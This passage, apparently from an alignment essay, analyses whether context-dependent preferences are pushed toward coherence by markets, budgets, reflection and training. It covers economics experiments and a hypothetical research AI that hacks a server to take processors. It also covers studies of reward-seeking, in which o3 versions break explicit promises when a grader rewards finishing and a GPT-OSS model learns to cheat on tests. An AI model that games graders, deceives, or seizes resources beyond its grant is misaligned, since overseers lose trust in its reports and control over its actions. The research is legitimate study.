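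Perhaps consistent children are simply more likely to take up trading. To find out, List and Millimet gave about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to some of the children who didn't trade, chosen by the hour they visited the mall. Seven months later they repeated the test with gum and candy bars, and 104 of the original participants came back.

| Group | Average change in inconsistencies per child |
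|---|---|
| Received no cards and did not trade | +0.09 |
| Received cards and traded them | −1.93 |
| – traded only the gift | −0.43 |
| – went on to trade regularly | −3.58 |

The difference of about two inconsistencies between the first two groups is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). Regular traders improved most, but they had chosen to keep trading and may have differed from the others in ways that also helped them learn. When List and Millimet relied only on who had received the gift, their estimates were too imprecise to show an effect. They attribute about half of the original gap between traders and others to differences in who takes up trading. In the published version, they report further evidence, from more than 800 people, that market experience makes choices more consistent.

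If the effect is real, the experience of trading cards made children's snack choices more consistent, even though nobody had exploited those choices. Cherry and colleagues found a similar spillover. Both results show consistency within each setting, not agreement between settings.

### Selection without a noticed loss

An agent can't learn from a loss that it doesn't recognize, but selection can still work against it. The agent that keeps separate accounts for A and B thinks it gains from every round trip, but each one leaves it with 1.8 Y less. If resources determine which agents survive and grow, these losses put it at a disadvantage.

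Suppose two firms start at the same size and each earn and reinvest 5 per cent a year, but one loses 1 per cent of its capital each year to traders who exploit differences between its departments. After 50 years, the other firm will be about 61 per cent larger. But if those differences suited the departments' different customers and raised the exploited firm's earnings to 7 per cent, it would outgrow its rival despite the loss to traders. Selection also has less effect on agents whose resources come from elsewhere, such as a household that wastes money at the supermarket but still gets its wages the next month.

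To estimate how strong the pressure might be, we need to know how much inconsistency costs. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured this with shopping data. Suppose that apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and a shopper buys 6 apples and 4 oranges for $16. The next week the prices are the other way round, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 6 oranges, again for $16. Each basket would have cost only $14 in the other week, so the shopper could have had the same fruit for $4 less. The *money pump index* is this amount as a share of total spending, here $4 out of $32, or 12.5 per cent. If the shopper buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the index is

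[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′).

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 made inconsistent purchases, but the index was typically only about 6 per cent, or $12.80 for a household with the average food budget of $213 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could have produced inconsistencies of this size, so they couldn't rule out that the households were perfectly consistent. They also found no sign that inconsistencies were worse between seasons, as would be expected if people's tastes changed with the time of year.

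Echenique and colleagues describe the trader who collects the $12.80 in their calculation as fictional, and they take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent people out of a market.

Poorer and less educated households had more severe inconsistencies. Choi and colleagues found some of the same patterns in a large field experiment that used a different measure of consistency. These correlations would fit the idea that inconsistency makes people poor, but poverty might also leave people less time to plan their shopping, or a lack of education might cause both problems. Even if the whole $12.80 was a real loss, about $150 a year is too little to explain much of the gap between rich and poor households. People who shop inconsistently could be making more expensive mistakes elsewhere, such as with savings or debt, but grocery receipts can't show this.

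In another of List and Millimet's experiments, all the buyers were children who had made inconsistent choices, but after a few rounds of bargaining, prices settled where standard theory predicts and the market was efficient. The sellers got more of the gains from trade than the buyers did, whereas the gains were split more equally when the buyers were consistent. The consistent buyers were also more experienced, which may have helped them bargain. Still, the experiment shows that a market can be efficient with inconsistent buyers in it, so we can't infer from a market's efficiency that competition has removed them.

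### Compartments as separate traders

We could also think of an agent's compartments as separate traders, each with orderly preferences and its own beliefs. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) shows that someone can exploit a group of such traders even if each one is individually coherent.

A bookmaker could profit from the agent that expected rain at the office and dry weather at home, and can profit in the same way from two people who disagree. If Ann will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and Ben will pay 60 cents for one worth $1 if it stays dry, the bookmaker sells both tickets and makes 20 cents whatever the weather. Ann and Ben each have coherent beliefs, and one of them will make a profit.

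Nau and McCardle apply this idea to games, in which the players are uncertain about each other's choices. In one of their examples, one player chooses a row and the other a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

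A row player who expects Right does best by choosing Top, and a column player who expects Top does best by choosing Left. Either player can therefore have a coherent reason to choose an outer row or column, but if both do, one of them has wrongly predicted the other's choice.

An outside observer can profit from this. Someone who chooses Top over Middle should be willing to accept a bet that pays the difference between what Top earns and what Middle would have earned. The observer makes such a bet for every comparison between an outer option and an alternative to it. If the players choose Top and Left, the row player gets 0. Middle would have paid 5 and Bottom 7, so the row player owes the observer 12. The column player gets 7. Centre would have paid 5 and Right 0, so the column player wins 9 from the observer, who keeps 3. The observer also wins 3 at the other corners, and wins 1 if only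 one player chooses an outer option. The observer wins nothing only if the players choose Middle and Centre.

Nau and McCardle prove that a combination of choices is safe in this sense exactly when it can occur in a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action, chosen with probabilities that everyone knows, and nobody expects to gain by doing something else. To avoid exploitation as a group, the players must act as if they agreed on the probabilities.

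The bookmaker's 20-cent profit gives neither Ann nor Ben a reason to reconsider, since neither has to cover the other's losses. A single agent that paid for both tickets from one budget would have a reason. But if several bookmakers competed for its business, the price of the two tickets together would fall towards their combined payout of $1, so the agent still might not have to settle its beliefs about the weather.

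## Long projects, shared budgets and reflection

An agent can lose from its own inconsistency even when nobody is trading with it. It only has to spend one budget on several things and value them at conflicting rates.

### A hospital with two prices for a life

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* takes an example from an experiment published in 2000. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. Most people in the experiment were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that better equipment saves lives too. In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has $100 million and cares only about the number of lives saved. His options include the transplant, which saves one life for $1 million, a dialysis machine, which saves three for $100,000, and training nurses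 in hygiene, which saves 100 for $10,000.

Suppose Robert lets two departments apply their own rules. The transplant department approves anything that costs up to $1 million per life saved, and the kidney department rejects anything above $30,000. The hospital therefore pays $1 million for the liver but turns down dialysis machines, which cost about $33,000 per life saved. Each department is consistent on its own, but if Robert moved the $1 million to the kidney department and bought ten machines that each saved three people, the hospital would save 30 lives instead of one.

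To rule out every such improvement, Robert has to make the last dollar do equally well everywhere. If L_i(m_i) is the number of lives that department i saves with m_i dollars, and L_i′ is the number that one more dollar would save, he needs

L_1′(m_1) = L_2′(m_2) = λ.

The price of a life is then 1/λ in both departments. Robert doesn't have to care about money or have a particular price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, his choices fit any price in that range. Large options complicate the rule. A programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert has to turn it down because he has only half the money.

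The argument works only if the departments share a scarce resource and someone cares about their combined result. If each department had a grant that it couldn't give away, Robert couldn't move money between them.

Prices per life can also differ without any waste if Robert doesn't value all lives equally. Suppose he values saving one ten-year-old as much as saving five seventy-year-olds. He should then be willing to pay five times as much per life in the children's ward as in the geriatric ward. Avoiding waste only requires that he get the same value from the last dollar spent in each ward.

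He has to stick to his ratio, though, or he could lose lives, just as Alice lost apples by trading at two different rates. An administrator who refused to compare children with old people could lose lives in the same way. An agent whose preferences don't cover how two contexts compare can therefore do worse under a shared budget, because it still has to divide the money between them.

### The price of a year of life

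Real life-saving programmes differ in price far more than Robert's two departments do. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 programmes and found large differences in the cost per life saved. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved, but some saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

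In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated what Americans could gain by moving money between life-saving measures, using the 185 for which they had national figures. According to Tengs's summary for the NCPA, an American think tank, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1,230,000 years.

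One of Tengs's examples moves $45,000 a year from controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants to screening newborns for sickle cell anaemia. The money pays to test the 20 per cent of black newborns who would otherwise miss the screening, and they gain 192 years of life in total. Tengs puts the cost of the emission controls at $5.4 million per year of life saved, so the people they protect lose about three days in total.

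The law professor Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that much of this money was never spent, so it could not have been redirected. The 1996 study included 90 environmental measures, but the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11 of them. Tengs said that the study treated just 20 of its 185 measures as having no implementation, so it must have counted spending on at least 59 rules that were never in force. Tengs answered that firms might have adopted some of these measures voluntarily, which Heinzerling finds implausible for measures this expensive. The study also listed some measures more than once and ignored benefits such as preventing non-fatal illness.

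These objections weaken the estimated gain more than they weaken the finding that prices differ. By Tengs's figures, Americans were spending about $253 million a year on heart transplants, at $158,000 per year of life saved, while a fifth of black newborns missed a test that cost $236 per year of life saved. Taking the $45,000 from transplants instead would have shortened heart patients' lives by about three and a half months in total. Still, regulators never adopted nine of the ten most expensive measures on the 1995 list.

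Graham and Vaupel had reported the disparities 15 years before the 1996 study, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why the disparities lasted. A better explanation is that the programmes had no shared budget. If the government stops requiring a factory to filter its emissions, the factory keeps the money and doesn't send it to a clinic. Unlike Robert, no one had to answer for the combined result. The parents of a child who dies for lack of a test can't know that the money went to a phosphorus plant.

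People also disagree about what the programmes are for. Heinzerling points out that counting years of life favours the young over the old, and that emission controls protect ecosystems as well as people. The programmes may therefore differ in price partly because they buy different things. She also asks why the study considered moving money only between life-saving programmes, when the government was subsidizing tobacco. A budget links everything it could pay for, so spending that is consistent across one list of options can be wasteful when the list is longer.

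### What a long project carries between contexts

A single agent working on a long project is more like Robert than like the American government. It can move money, computing time and notes between kinds of work, and its plans may span several contexts. These connections don't all put the same pressure on its preferences to agree across contexts.

Suppose an AI agent has 100 hours of computing time to divide between testing software and writing to customers. Ellis and Freeman compare the gain from evaluating such choices jointly to the gain from specialization in trade. But as with the coffee pods, the agent only has to value an hour equally in both kinds of work. If it prefers blunt wording in bug reports and tactful wording in letters, and both take equally long to write, sharing a budget is no reason to change either preference.

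Memory lets an agent use information from one context in another. The agent that ran the Stockholm café could have seen that it already had enough rubber gloves if it had remembered its earlier orders. An agent that remembers its past choices can evaluate them together with new ones, but this doesn't require its preferences to agree across contexts, and it can also use its memory to avoid losses in other ways.

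When a project passes through several contexts, the agent needs consistent preferences about anything that more than one stage can change. Suppose an agent is writing a manual. When drafting, it prefers more detail and spends an hour adding ten pages. When editing, it prefers brevity and spends an hour cutting them. Each round takes two hours and leaves the manual as it was, so the agent is running a money pump on itself. To finish, it has to settle how long the manual should be, but it can still prefer brevity in emails and detail in speeches.

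The more contexts a project spans, the more preferences it links. A plan would link all of them only if its success depended on everything the agent does. For example, an agent that wanted only to be as rich as possible in thirty years would have a reason to watch its spending in every context. But that agent already wants the same thing everywhere, so the example doesn't explain why an agent with divided preferences would come to have a single goal.

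### Whether divided goals survive reflection

Even if a project doesn't force an agent's goals to agree, the agent might change them after reflecting on them. The AI safety writers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss this in their unfinished dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*. MacDermott thinks a highly capable system has to be good at pursuing goals, but that its goals could depend on the context. Gillen claims that such goals are unstable under reflection.

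Their main example is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project. It could get more processors by hacking into a server. MacDermott imagines that the AI knows how to do this but never considers it, because it plans only within the research methods it has learned. Gillen agrees that the AI could be stable if a rule against taking processors were part of what it wanted. It would then be like the agent whose utility function includes the context, and so has no conflict to resolve.

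MacDermott has in mind a looser set of learned habits. The same AI might plan its chess moves by searching ahead and choose its jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It could also know about many subjects while planning in only a few of them. Gillen accepts this for less capable systems, but expects it to become less true as abilities become more general. Research constantly requires an AI to notice what it lacks, find it and use it. An AI that had learned to do this in thousands of situations would probably also do it when it lacked processors. Gillen adds that a truly novel project would include more than ten steps that differ more from the AI's training than taking the processors would. MacDermott has no refutation, but isn't sure how to measure a step's difference from training.

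In another of their examples, developers train the AI to favour the research style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott expects this to change which ideas the AI considers, without changing its goal. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen replies that the change might not last. After six months, the AI could notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and practise having them. If the training had changed the AI's goal instead, it would plausibly keep the style even after discovering that this made it worse at something else it wanted.

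This supports a narrower claim than the one Gillen started with. Reflection can remove a habit that gets in the way of a goal, but it tends to preserve the goals themselves. An agent that is careful with money at the office but careless at home out of habit may correct this once it notices. But if it wants different things in the two places, it has nothing to correct unless one goal interferes with the other. We should therefore expect a reflective agent to get better at planning in every context, but not necessarily to plan for the same thing in all of them.

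Gillen and MacDermott stopped before they discussed reflection properly. Gillen calls it "probably the biggest hurdle" for MacDermott's view, and guesses that MacDermott would answer that developers could train an AI not to reflect, with only a small loss of ability. In the comments, one reader suggests that people are already like this, such as an accountant who works for the Nazis for decades and thinks only about accounting. The reply is that difficult work involves failing and rethinking the whole approach. An AI might rethink its methods without questioning its goals, but that limit would have to hold through months of work on a problem, even though the limit made the problem harder to solve.

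### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to reform

The argument from reflection assumes that an agent that notices an inconsistency will want to remove it. Katja Grace includes this among her conditions for a pressure towards coherence, but asks why the agent would want to. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. If it buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1, neither trade makes it worse off by its own valuations. It has lost a dollar, but if it trusts both valuations, it will consider having the dollar no better than not having it.

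The same problem affects everything else the agent can buy with money. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple and also two apples. By combining such exchanges, the agent can move between almost any two collections of goods without seeming to lose. It could therefore see either more coherent or less coherent preferences as an improvement. Grace has the impression that people become more coherent over time, and she asks why the same would be true of an AI.

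Part of the answer is that people don't trust all their valuations equally. Robert might defend each department's rule until someone showed him that 29 people had died as a result. He would then give up one of the rules, because he cares more about how many people live than about either rule. Alice has a similar reason to reconsider her trades. An agent with separate accounts and no ranking of the total has no such reason, so thinking about its trades might not lead it to change anything.

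### What people change when they see their own choices

In several experiments, researchers have shown people their inconsistent choices and let them decide how to respond. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same gamble could appear in different forms, such as a single lottery or a two-stage lottery. If a student chose differently in two forms, the experimenters showed the student both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ.

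Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistencies between forms fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and intransitive choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. When asked about their choices, students revised 46 per cent of the inconsistent ones but only 1.9 per cent of those that were already consistent, which suggests they weren't just trying to please the experimenters. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that the revisions made students systematically more or less cautious. Inconsistencies didn't decline in one kind of case, where choices depended on what might have happened but didn't, much as Maurice's depended on which holiday he had turned down.

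In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used real money and asked participants about the rules before asking them to choose. Participants could have a choice made for them according to a rule such as transitivity. About 85 per cent wanted this for the standard rules, but only about 10 per cent wanted it for rules with the opposite conclusion. People who wanted a rule broke it about as often as people who didn't. When shown the conflict, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

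Later work suggests that people are less willing to correct some of their violations. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

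Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the deliberately implausible rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. One lottery pays €30 with a 20 per cent chance, €9 with a 42 per cent chance, and otherwise nothing. Another has the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so it is worse. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the worse lottery pays €30 and the better one pays nothing. Someone who wants to avoid regretting their choice in that case might choose the worse lottery on purpose.

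Herweg and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule they tested except the one against choosing a plainly worse lottery.

The results differ on how often people stand by their violations, and they clearly depend on the design of the experiment. But together they suggest that people stop responding to differences they consider irrelevant, such as whether a lottery has one stage or two, and often keep responding to those they care about, such as regret. This is evidence that reflection would not remove every difference between contexts. The participants were also choosing between gambles for money, where it is fairly easy to see that two options are the same, and none had to decide whether to stop wanting different things at work and at home.

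### The cost of considering everything together

Reflection takes time, and so does choosing between combinations of actions. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. A shopper deciding which of 300 products to buy makes 300 decisions if they judge each product separately, but comparing every possible basket would mean considering 2³⁰⁰ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

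In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) proves that this can force an agent to bracket its choices. The agent faces many decisions at once, each with its own menu of options. Its choices are *tractable* if some algorithm can make them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menus' description. Camara assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast general solution method.

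Suppose an investor has to choose one of two tickets in each of many decisions. Each ticket pays $1 in some outcomes and nothing in the others. The investor wants to be sure of getting at least $1 and doesn't care about getting more. The difficulty is that a ticket's usefulness depends on which outcomes the other tickets cover, so swapping one ticket to cover a gap may open another. Finding a set of tickets that covers every outcome is equivalent to satisfiability, a problem in logic that has no fast general method if P ≠ NP.

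Camara's first theorem covers agents that treat all their decisions alike, as an investor does who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from. If such an agent maximizes expected utility and its choices are tractable, its utility function must have the form

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

With this function, the best choice in one decision never depends on the others, so the agent behaves exactly like a narrow bracketer. If the agent cares only about its total income, f must be linear, so the agent ignores risk.

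Without the assumption that all decisions are alike, an agent can take some connections between them into account. Camara gives the example of someone choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. They can work out the best purchases for each place separately and then choose the place. This remains tractable if the connections don't become too dense as the number of decisions grows.

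Many agents, such as an investor who wants to avoid risk, will have goals that don't fit these limits. Camara shows that for many such goals, tractable choices that maximize the expected value of some utility function can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result. Other tractable methods can guarantee at least half of it, but no utility function fits the choices they produce. An agent with limited time may therefore meet its own goals better by making choices that look inconsistent.

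This result is about the hardest cases. *Tractable Choice* describes a method that takes a minute for 99 per cent of problems and a year for the rest. An agent could run it for one minute and settle for something worse if it had no answer by then. The agent would make the best choice almost every time, but wouldn't count as rational in Camara's sense. The theorems also concern how well an agent does as the number of decisions grows. They don't limit how well it can do on one particular set of decisions, since it could have memorized the answer.

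Some agreement is easy to achieve. Robert can tell every department to approve whatever costs less than $50,000 per life saved, and adjust the figure if money runs short or is left over. The departments can then decide separately without wasting much, because the total benefit is the sum of the lives each one saves. If Robert also wanted to avoid any year with an unusually large number of deaths, a single price would no longer be enough. Each department would need to know which risks the others were taking, as in the investor's problem with the tickets.

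## Training pressure and what it does to language models

Most of the agents discussed so far could change their preferences only after they lost something and noticed the loss. A language model gets its preferences earlier, when its developers train it. Training might therefore make a model's preferences agree across contexts even if no trader, rival or long project ever would.

### What training rewards

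In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually an automated one) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The model's *policy* π is its rule for turning what it observes into what it does. If f_c is the share of training tasks that come from context c, and R_c(π_c) is the average score that the policy's behavior earns there, training aims to maximize

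J(π) = Σ f_c·R_c(π_c).

Suppose that the policy can tell the contexts apart, and that the model has enough capacity to learn a different behavior for each. We can then choose every π_c separately, so the highest possible score is

max J = Σ f_c·max R_c(π_c).

The best behavior in one context doesn't depend on what the grader rewards in another. It also doesn't depend on whether the first context supplies 90 per cent of the tasks or 1 per cent.

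Such training can even teach a model to make trades that add up to a loss. Suppose that one grader values an X at 3 Y in context A and another values it at 1 Y in context B, like the agent with separate accounts. If the model buys an X for 2.9 Y in A and sells it for 1.1 Y in B, each trade earns it 0.1 points, so training makes both trades more likely. The model loses 1.8 Y overall, but neither grader's score includes that loss.

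Real training rarely keeps contexts this separate. The reward in one can affect behavior in another in four ways.

- Some tasks span contexts. The objective then includes a term such as f_AB·R_AB(π_A, π_B), which depends on how the two behaviors combine.
- The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce the model's behavior everywhere. If ∇R_A is the direction in which changing the weights raises the score in A fastest, a small step of size η in that direction changes the score in B by about η·∇R_A·∇R_B. Practice in A can therefore improve or damage what the model does in B.
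- The model may be unable to tell two contexts apart, and then has to behave the same way in both. Suppose its score falls with the square of the distance between its exchange rate and the grader's, which is 3 in A and 1 in B. If 75 per cent of the tasks come from A, the best single rate is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5.
- Developers can subtract a penalty for inconsistency from the score.

Tasks that span contexts create exploitation pressure when conflicting choices lower the combined score, whether because a trader profits or because the model wastes its own work. A penalty creates the same pressure if it measures how much an adversary could win. Shared weights and indistinguishable contexts, by contrast, can make preferences agree even if nobody could have profited from the disagreement. The trader can't exploit the model that settles on a rate of 2.5, but only because that model couldn't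 distinguish the graders.

### When a uniform policy wins

The agent that lengthened its manual when drafting and shortened it when editing shows how much effect tasks that involve both can have. Suppose some training tasks require only a draft, others only an edit, and a share p a whole manual.

A split policy prefers detail in drafts and brevity in edits. It scores 1 on tasks with a single stage but 0.6 on whole manuals, where it undoes its own work. A uniform policy aims for the same middling length at both stages, and scores 0.9 on the single-stage tasks and 1 on whole manuals. Their average scores are

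split: (1 − p) + 0.6p = 1 − 0.4p
uniform: 0.9(1 − p) + p = 0.9 + 0.1p.

The uniform policy wins only if whole manuals make up more than 20 per cent of the tasks. At 10 per cent, it loses 0.91 to 0.96.

Now consider a joint policy. It keeps both preferences for single-stage tasks, but when it has a whole manual to write, it settles the length before it starts. If it does this perfectly, it scores 1 on everything and beats both of the others for any mixture of tasks. It doesn't have to be perfect, either. If it scores s on whole manuals, it still beats the uniform policy as long as

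p < 0.1/(1.1 − s).

With s = 0.9, that covers every mixture in which whole manuals make up less than half of the tasks.

The joint policy works because the model can tell that it has a whole manual to write. Writing the whole manual is then a separate context, so the behavior that training rewards there doesn't limit the model's preferences in the single-stage tasks. A task that spans both stages forces a compromise only when the model can't recognize it as one task, for instance because the drafting and editing arrive in separate conversations with no sign that they are connected. The bettor in Goldstein's argument relies on the same ignorance. A model with a better memory and a better understanding of its situation would therefore be under less pressure to make its preferences agree, provided it used both to plan ahead.

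This result describes the best policy, which training may not find. Training might reach the uniform policy first and stop improving, or the model might never learn to plan the length of a manual. Such a model would be uniform because of how it learned, even though a non-uniform policy would score higher.

### Counting the possible preferences

Training leaves room for preferences to differ between contexts, and there is a counting argument that they almost certainly will. Three outcomes can be strictly ranked in six ways. An agent that could have any of these rankings in each of ten contexts has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sets of preferences, and only six of those have the same ranking in every context. Real systems encounter far more than ten contexts. On this argument, because training starts from random weights, we should expect the resulting system's preferences to vary.

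The arithmetic is right, but a network with random weights is not a random draw from that list. Because the same weights handle every input, the network tends to treat similar inputs alike, and training changes many of its responses at once. A similar count would show that almost no possible way of answering sums gets every sum right, yet models learn to add. The count also groups an agent whose exchange rates differ by 1 per cent in a single context with one that wants opposite things everywhere, so it doesn't show how many agents have differences large enough to cover a trader's costs.

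A better argument for the same conclusion starts from the fact that a grader can't observe what an agent wants. Suppose training rewards an agent for travelling from one town to another by way of two villages. One agent wants to reach the far town from the start and works out the route. Another wants only to reach the next place on the road, and forms a new goal each time it arrives. They take the same steps and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the agent with a single goal.

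That is true if the road never changes. If the developers sometimes close it, the agent that wants to reach the far town can plan a detour, but the agent with only local goals has to learn new ones for each closure. With enough variation, one goal is easier to learn than a long list of local ones. This supports Gillen's view that an AI doing novel research would need goals that reach beyond the methods it had learned. However, the goal needs to cover only the tasks that vary together. An agent could want to reach the far town whenever it makes deliveries and want something unrelated when it writes letters.

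A model's preferences are harder to predict in contexts that never occur in training. These contexts have a share f_c of zero, so the model's behavior in them doesn't affect J, and its preferences there depend on how it generalizes from training. It might carry over a goal from one familiar context, combine goals from several, or behave with no clear goal. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt a confident forecast that preferences will agree across contexts, but it isn't evidence that they will disagree.

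### One strategy for many graders

Training could also give a model the same aim in many contexts because one strategy earns reward in all of them. An example is *reward-seeking*, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to achieve.

Varied training should favor a general strategy of pleasing graders over habits that work in only one environment (a set of tasks with its own grader). Suppose each round of training takes place in one environment and multiplies the odds of every strategy that works there by 1.1. After 100 rounds in a single environment, the odds of the general strategy and of a habit that works only there have both grown about 13,800-fold, so whichever was rarer at the start is still rarer. If the developers instead spend ten rounds in each of ten environments, the odds of each habit grow only 2.6-fold, while those of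 the general strategy still grow 13,800-fold. The general strategy then overtakes the habits even if it started out 1,000 times rarer.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward over behavior that earns reward without it. In this model too, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough diversity it dominates even when its initial probability is low. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so for each tenfold drop in the initial probability, diversity must increase by about the same factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

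Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues its developers' goals as long as the grader and developers agree, so the experimenters trained two copies of each version on invented documents in which they disagreed. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. Putting these claims in the prompt might not have worked, because the model could disbelieve them or recognize them as a test.

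In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to finish. The early version broke it 40 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the preferences the documents attributed to the grader, on matters such as quotation marks, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's tendency to favour one of them changed much less during training, so the training seems to have increased its sensitivity to graders in particular.

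The trait can also result from narrower training. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat on tests to get reward. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, forum user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or not varied enough, but that is a guess. The result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

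A model that seeks reward everywhere has the same aim in every context, as the argument from exploitability predicts, but for a different reason. Reward-seeking spreads because it earns reward in each environment separately, and it would spread just as well if nobody ever combined the model's choices. A trader could still exploit the model. If the graders in A and B value an X differently, the model adopts a different rate in each context, and the trader can profit from the difference. A model that cares only about the reward in each context wouldn't count this as a loss. Its behavior would also look inconsistent to anyone who didn't know its aim, because it would keep its promises under one grader and break them under another.

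Even this uniformity may have limits. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders when a task resembles its training but fall back on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments like these quantitatively. If researchers treated agreement across contexts as a trait, they might be able to separate the effect of a shared strategy from the effect of losses on tasks that span contexts.

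### Why better forecasters are harder to exploit

Andrews describes two studies that together give more direct evidence that training can make a model harder to exploit, but they concern beliefs rather than preferences. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for logically related forecasts, such as the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. They measured inconsistency as arbitrage, the amount by which an adversary could improve on the forecasts whatever the outcome. Even models that reasoned at length were substantially inconsistent, and more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling open-ended reasoning to predict the future*, trained a model by reinforcement learning on how events turned out. The model's arbitrage violations on the tests by Paleka and colleagues fell, although the training didn't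 target consistency.

This is less surprising than it looks. Suppose that a grader deducts the squared difference between each forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected deduction is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. Training can move each forecast towards its own best value without considering any of the others. True probabilities obey the rules of probability, so the closer the forecasts come to them, the less a bettor can take. The agent that gave probabilities of 0.51 to both S and its negation would face a total deduction of 0.5002 whichever was true. With 0.50 for each, it would face 0.5000.

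The forecasts become consistent because they all approach the same facts. This doesn't require an adversary or a shared budget to connect them, and the objective can still be a sum of separate terms. The probability of rain tomorrow is the same whether someone asks at the office or at home, so a forecaster trained in both places should end up giving the same answer in each.

Preferences don't have to converge in this way. There may be no correct exchange rate between X and Y for a model to approach. If the graders in two contexts reward different rates, more training will make the model better at using a different rate in each. The result from Chandak and colleagues is therefore good evidence that training can reduce exploitability as a side effect, but it is little evidence about whether a model will come to want the same things in different contexts.

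### A penalty for being exploitable

Andrews proposes adding a penalty for exploitability to the training objective. Developers would generate artificial choices, collect the model's answers and compute the penalty from them. For probabilities, the penalty is the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model, as in Andrews and Sarkar's tests. For purchases, Andrews uses an index devised by the economist S. N. Afriat. Normally, a purchase shows that the shopper preferred it to any other basket they could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction e for which the purchases don't contradict each other when each is compared only with baskets that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The penalty is 1 − e.

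The shopper who spent $16 a week on apples and oranges could have bought each week's basket for $14 at the other week's prices. The index is 14/16, or 0.875, and the penalty is 12.5 per cent.

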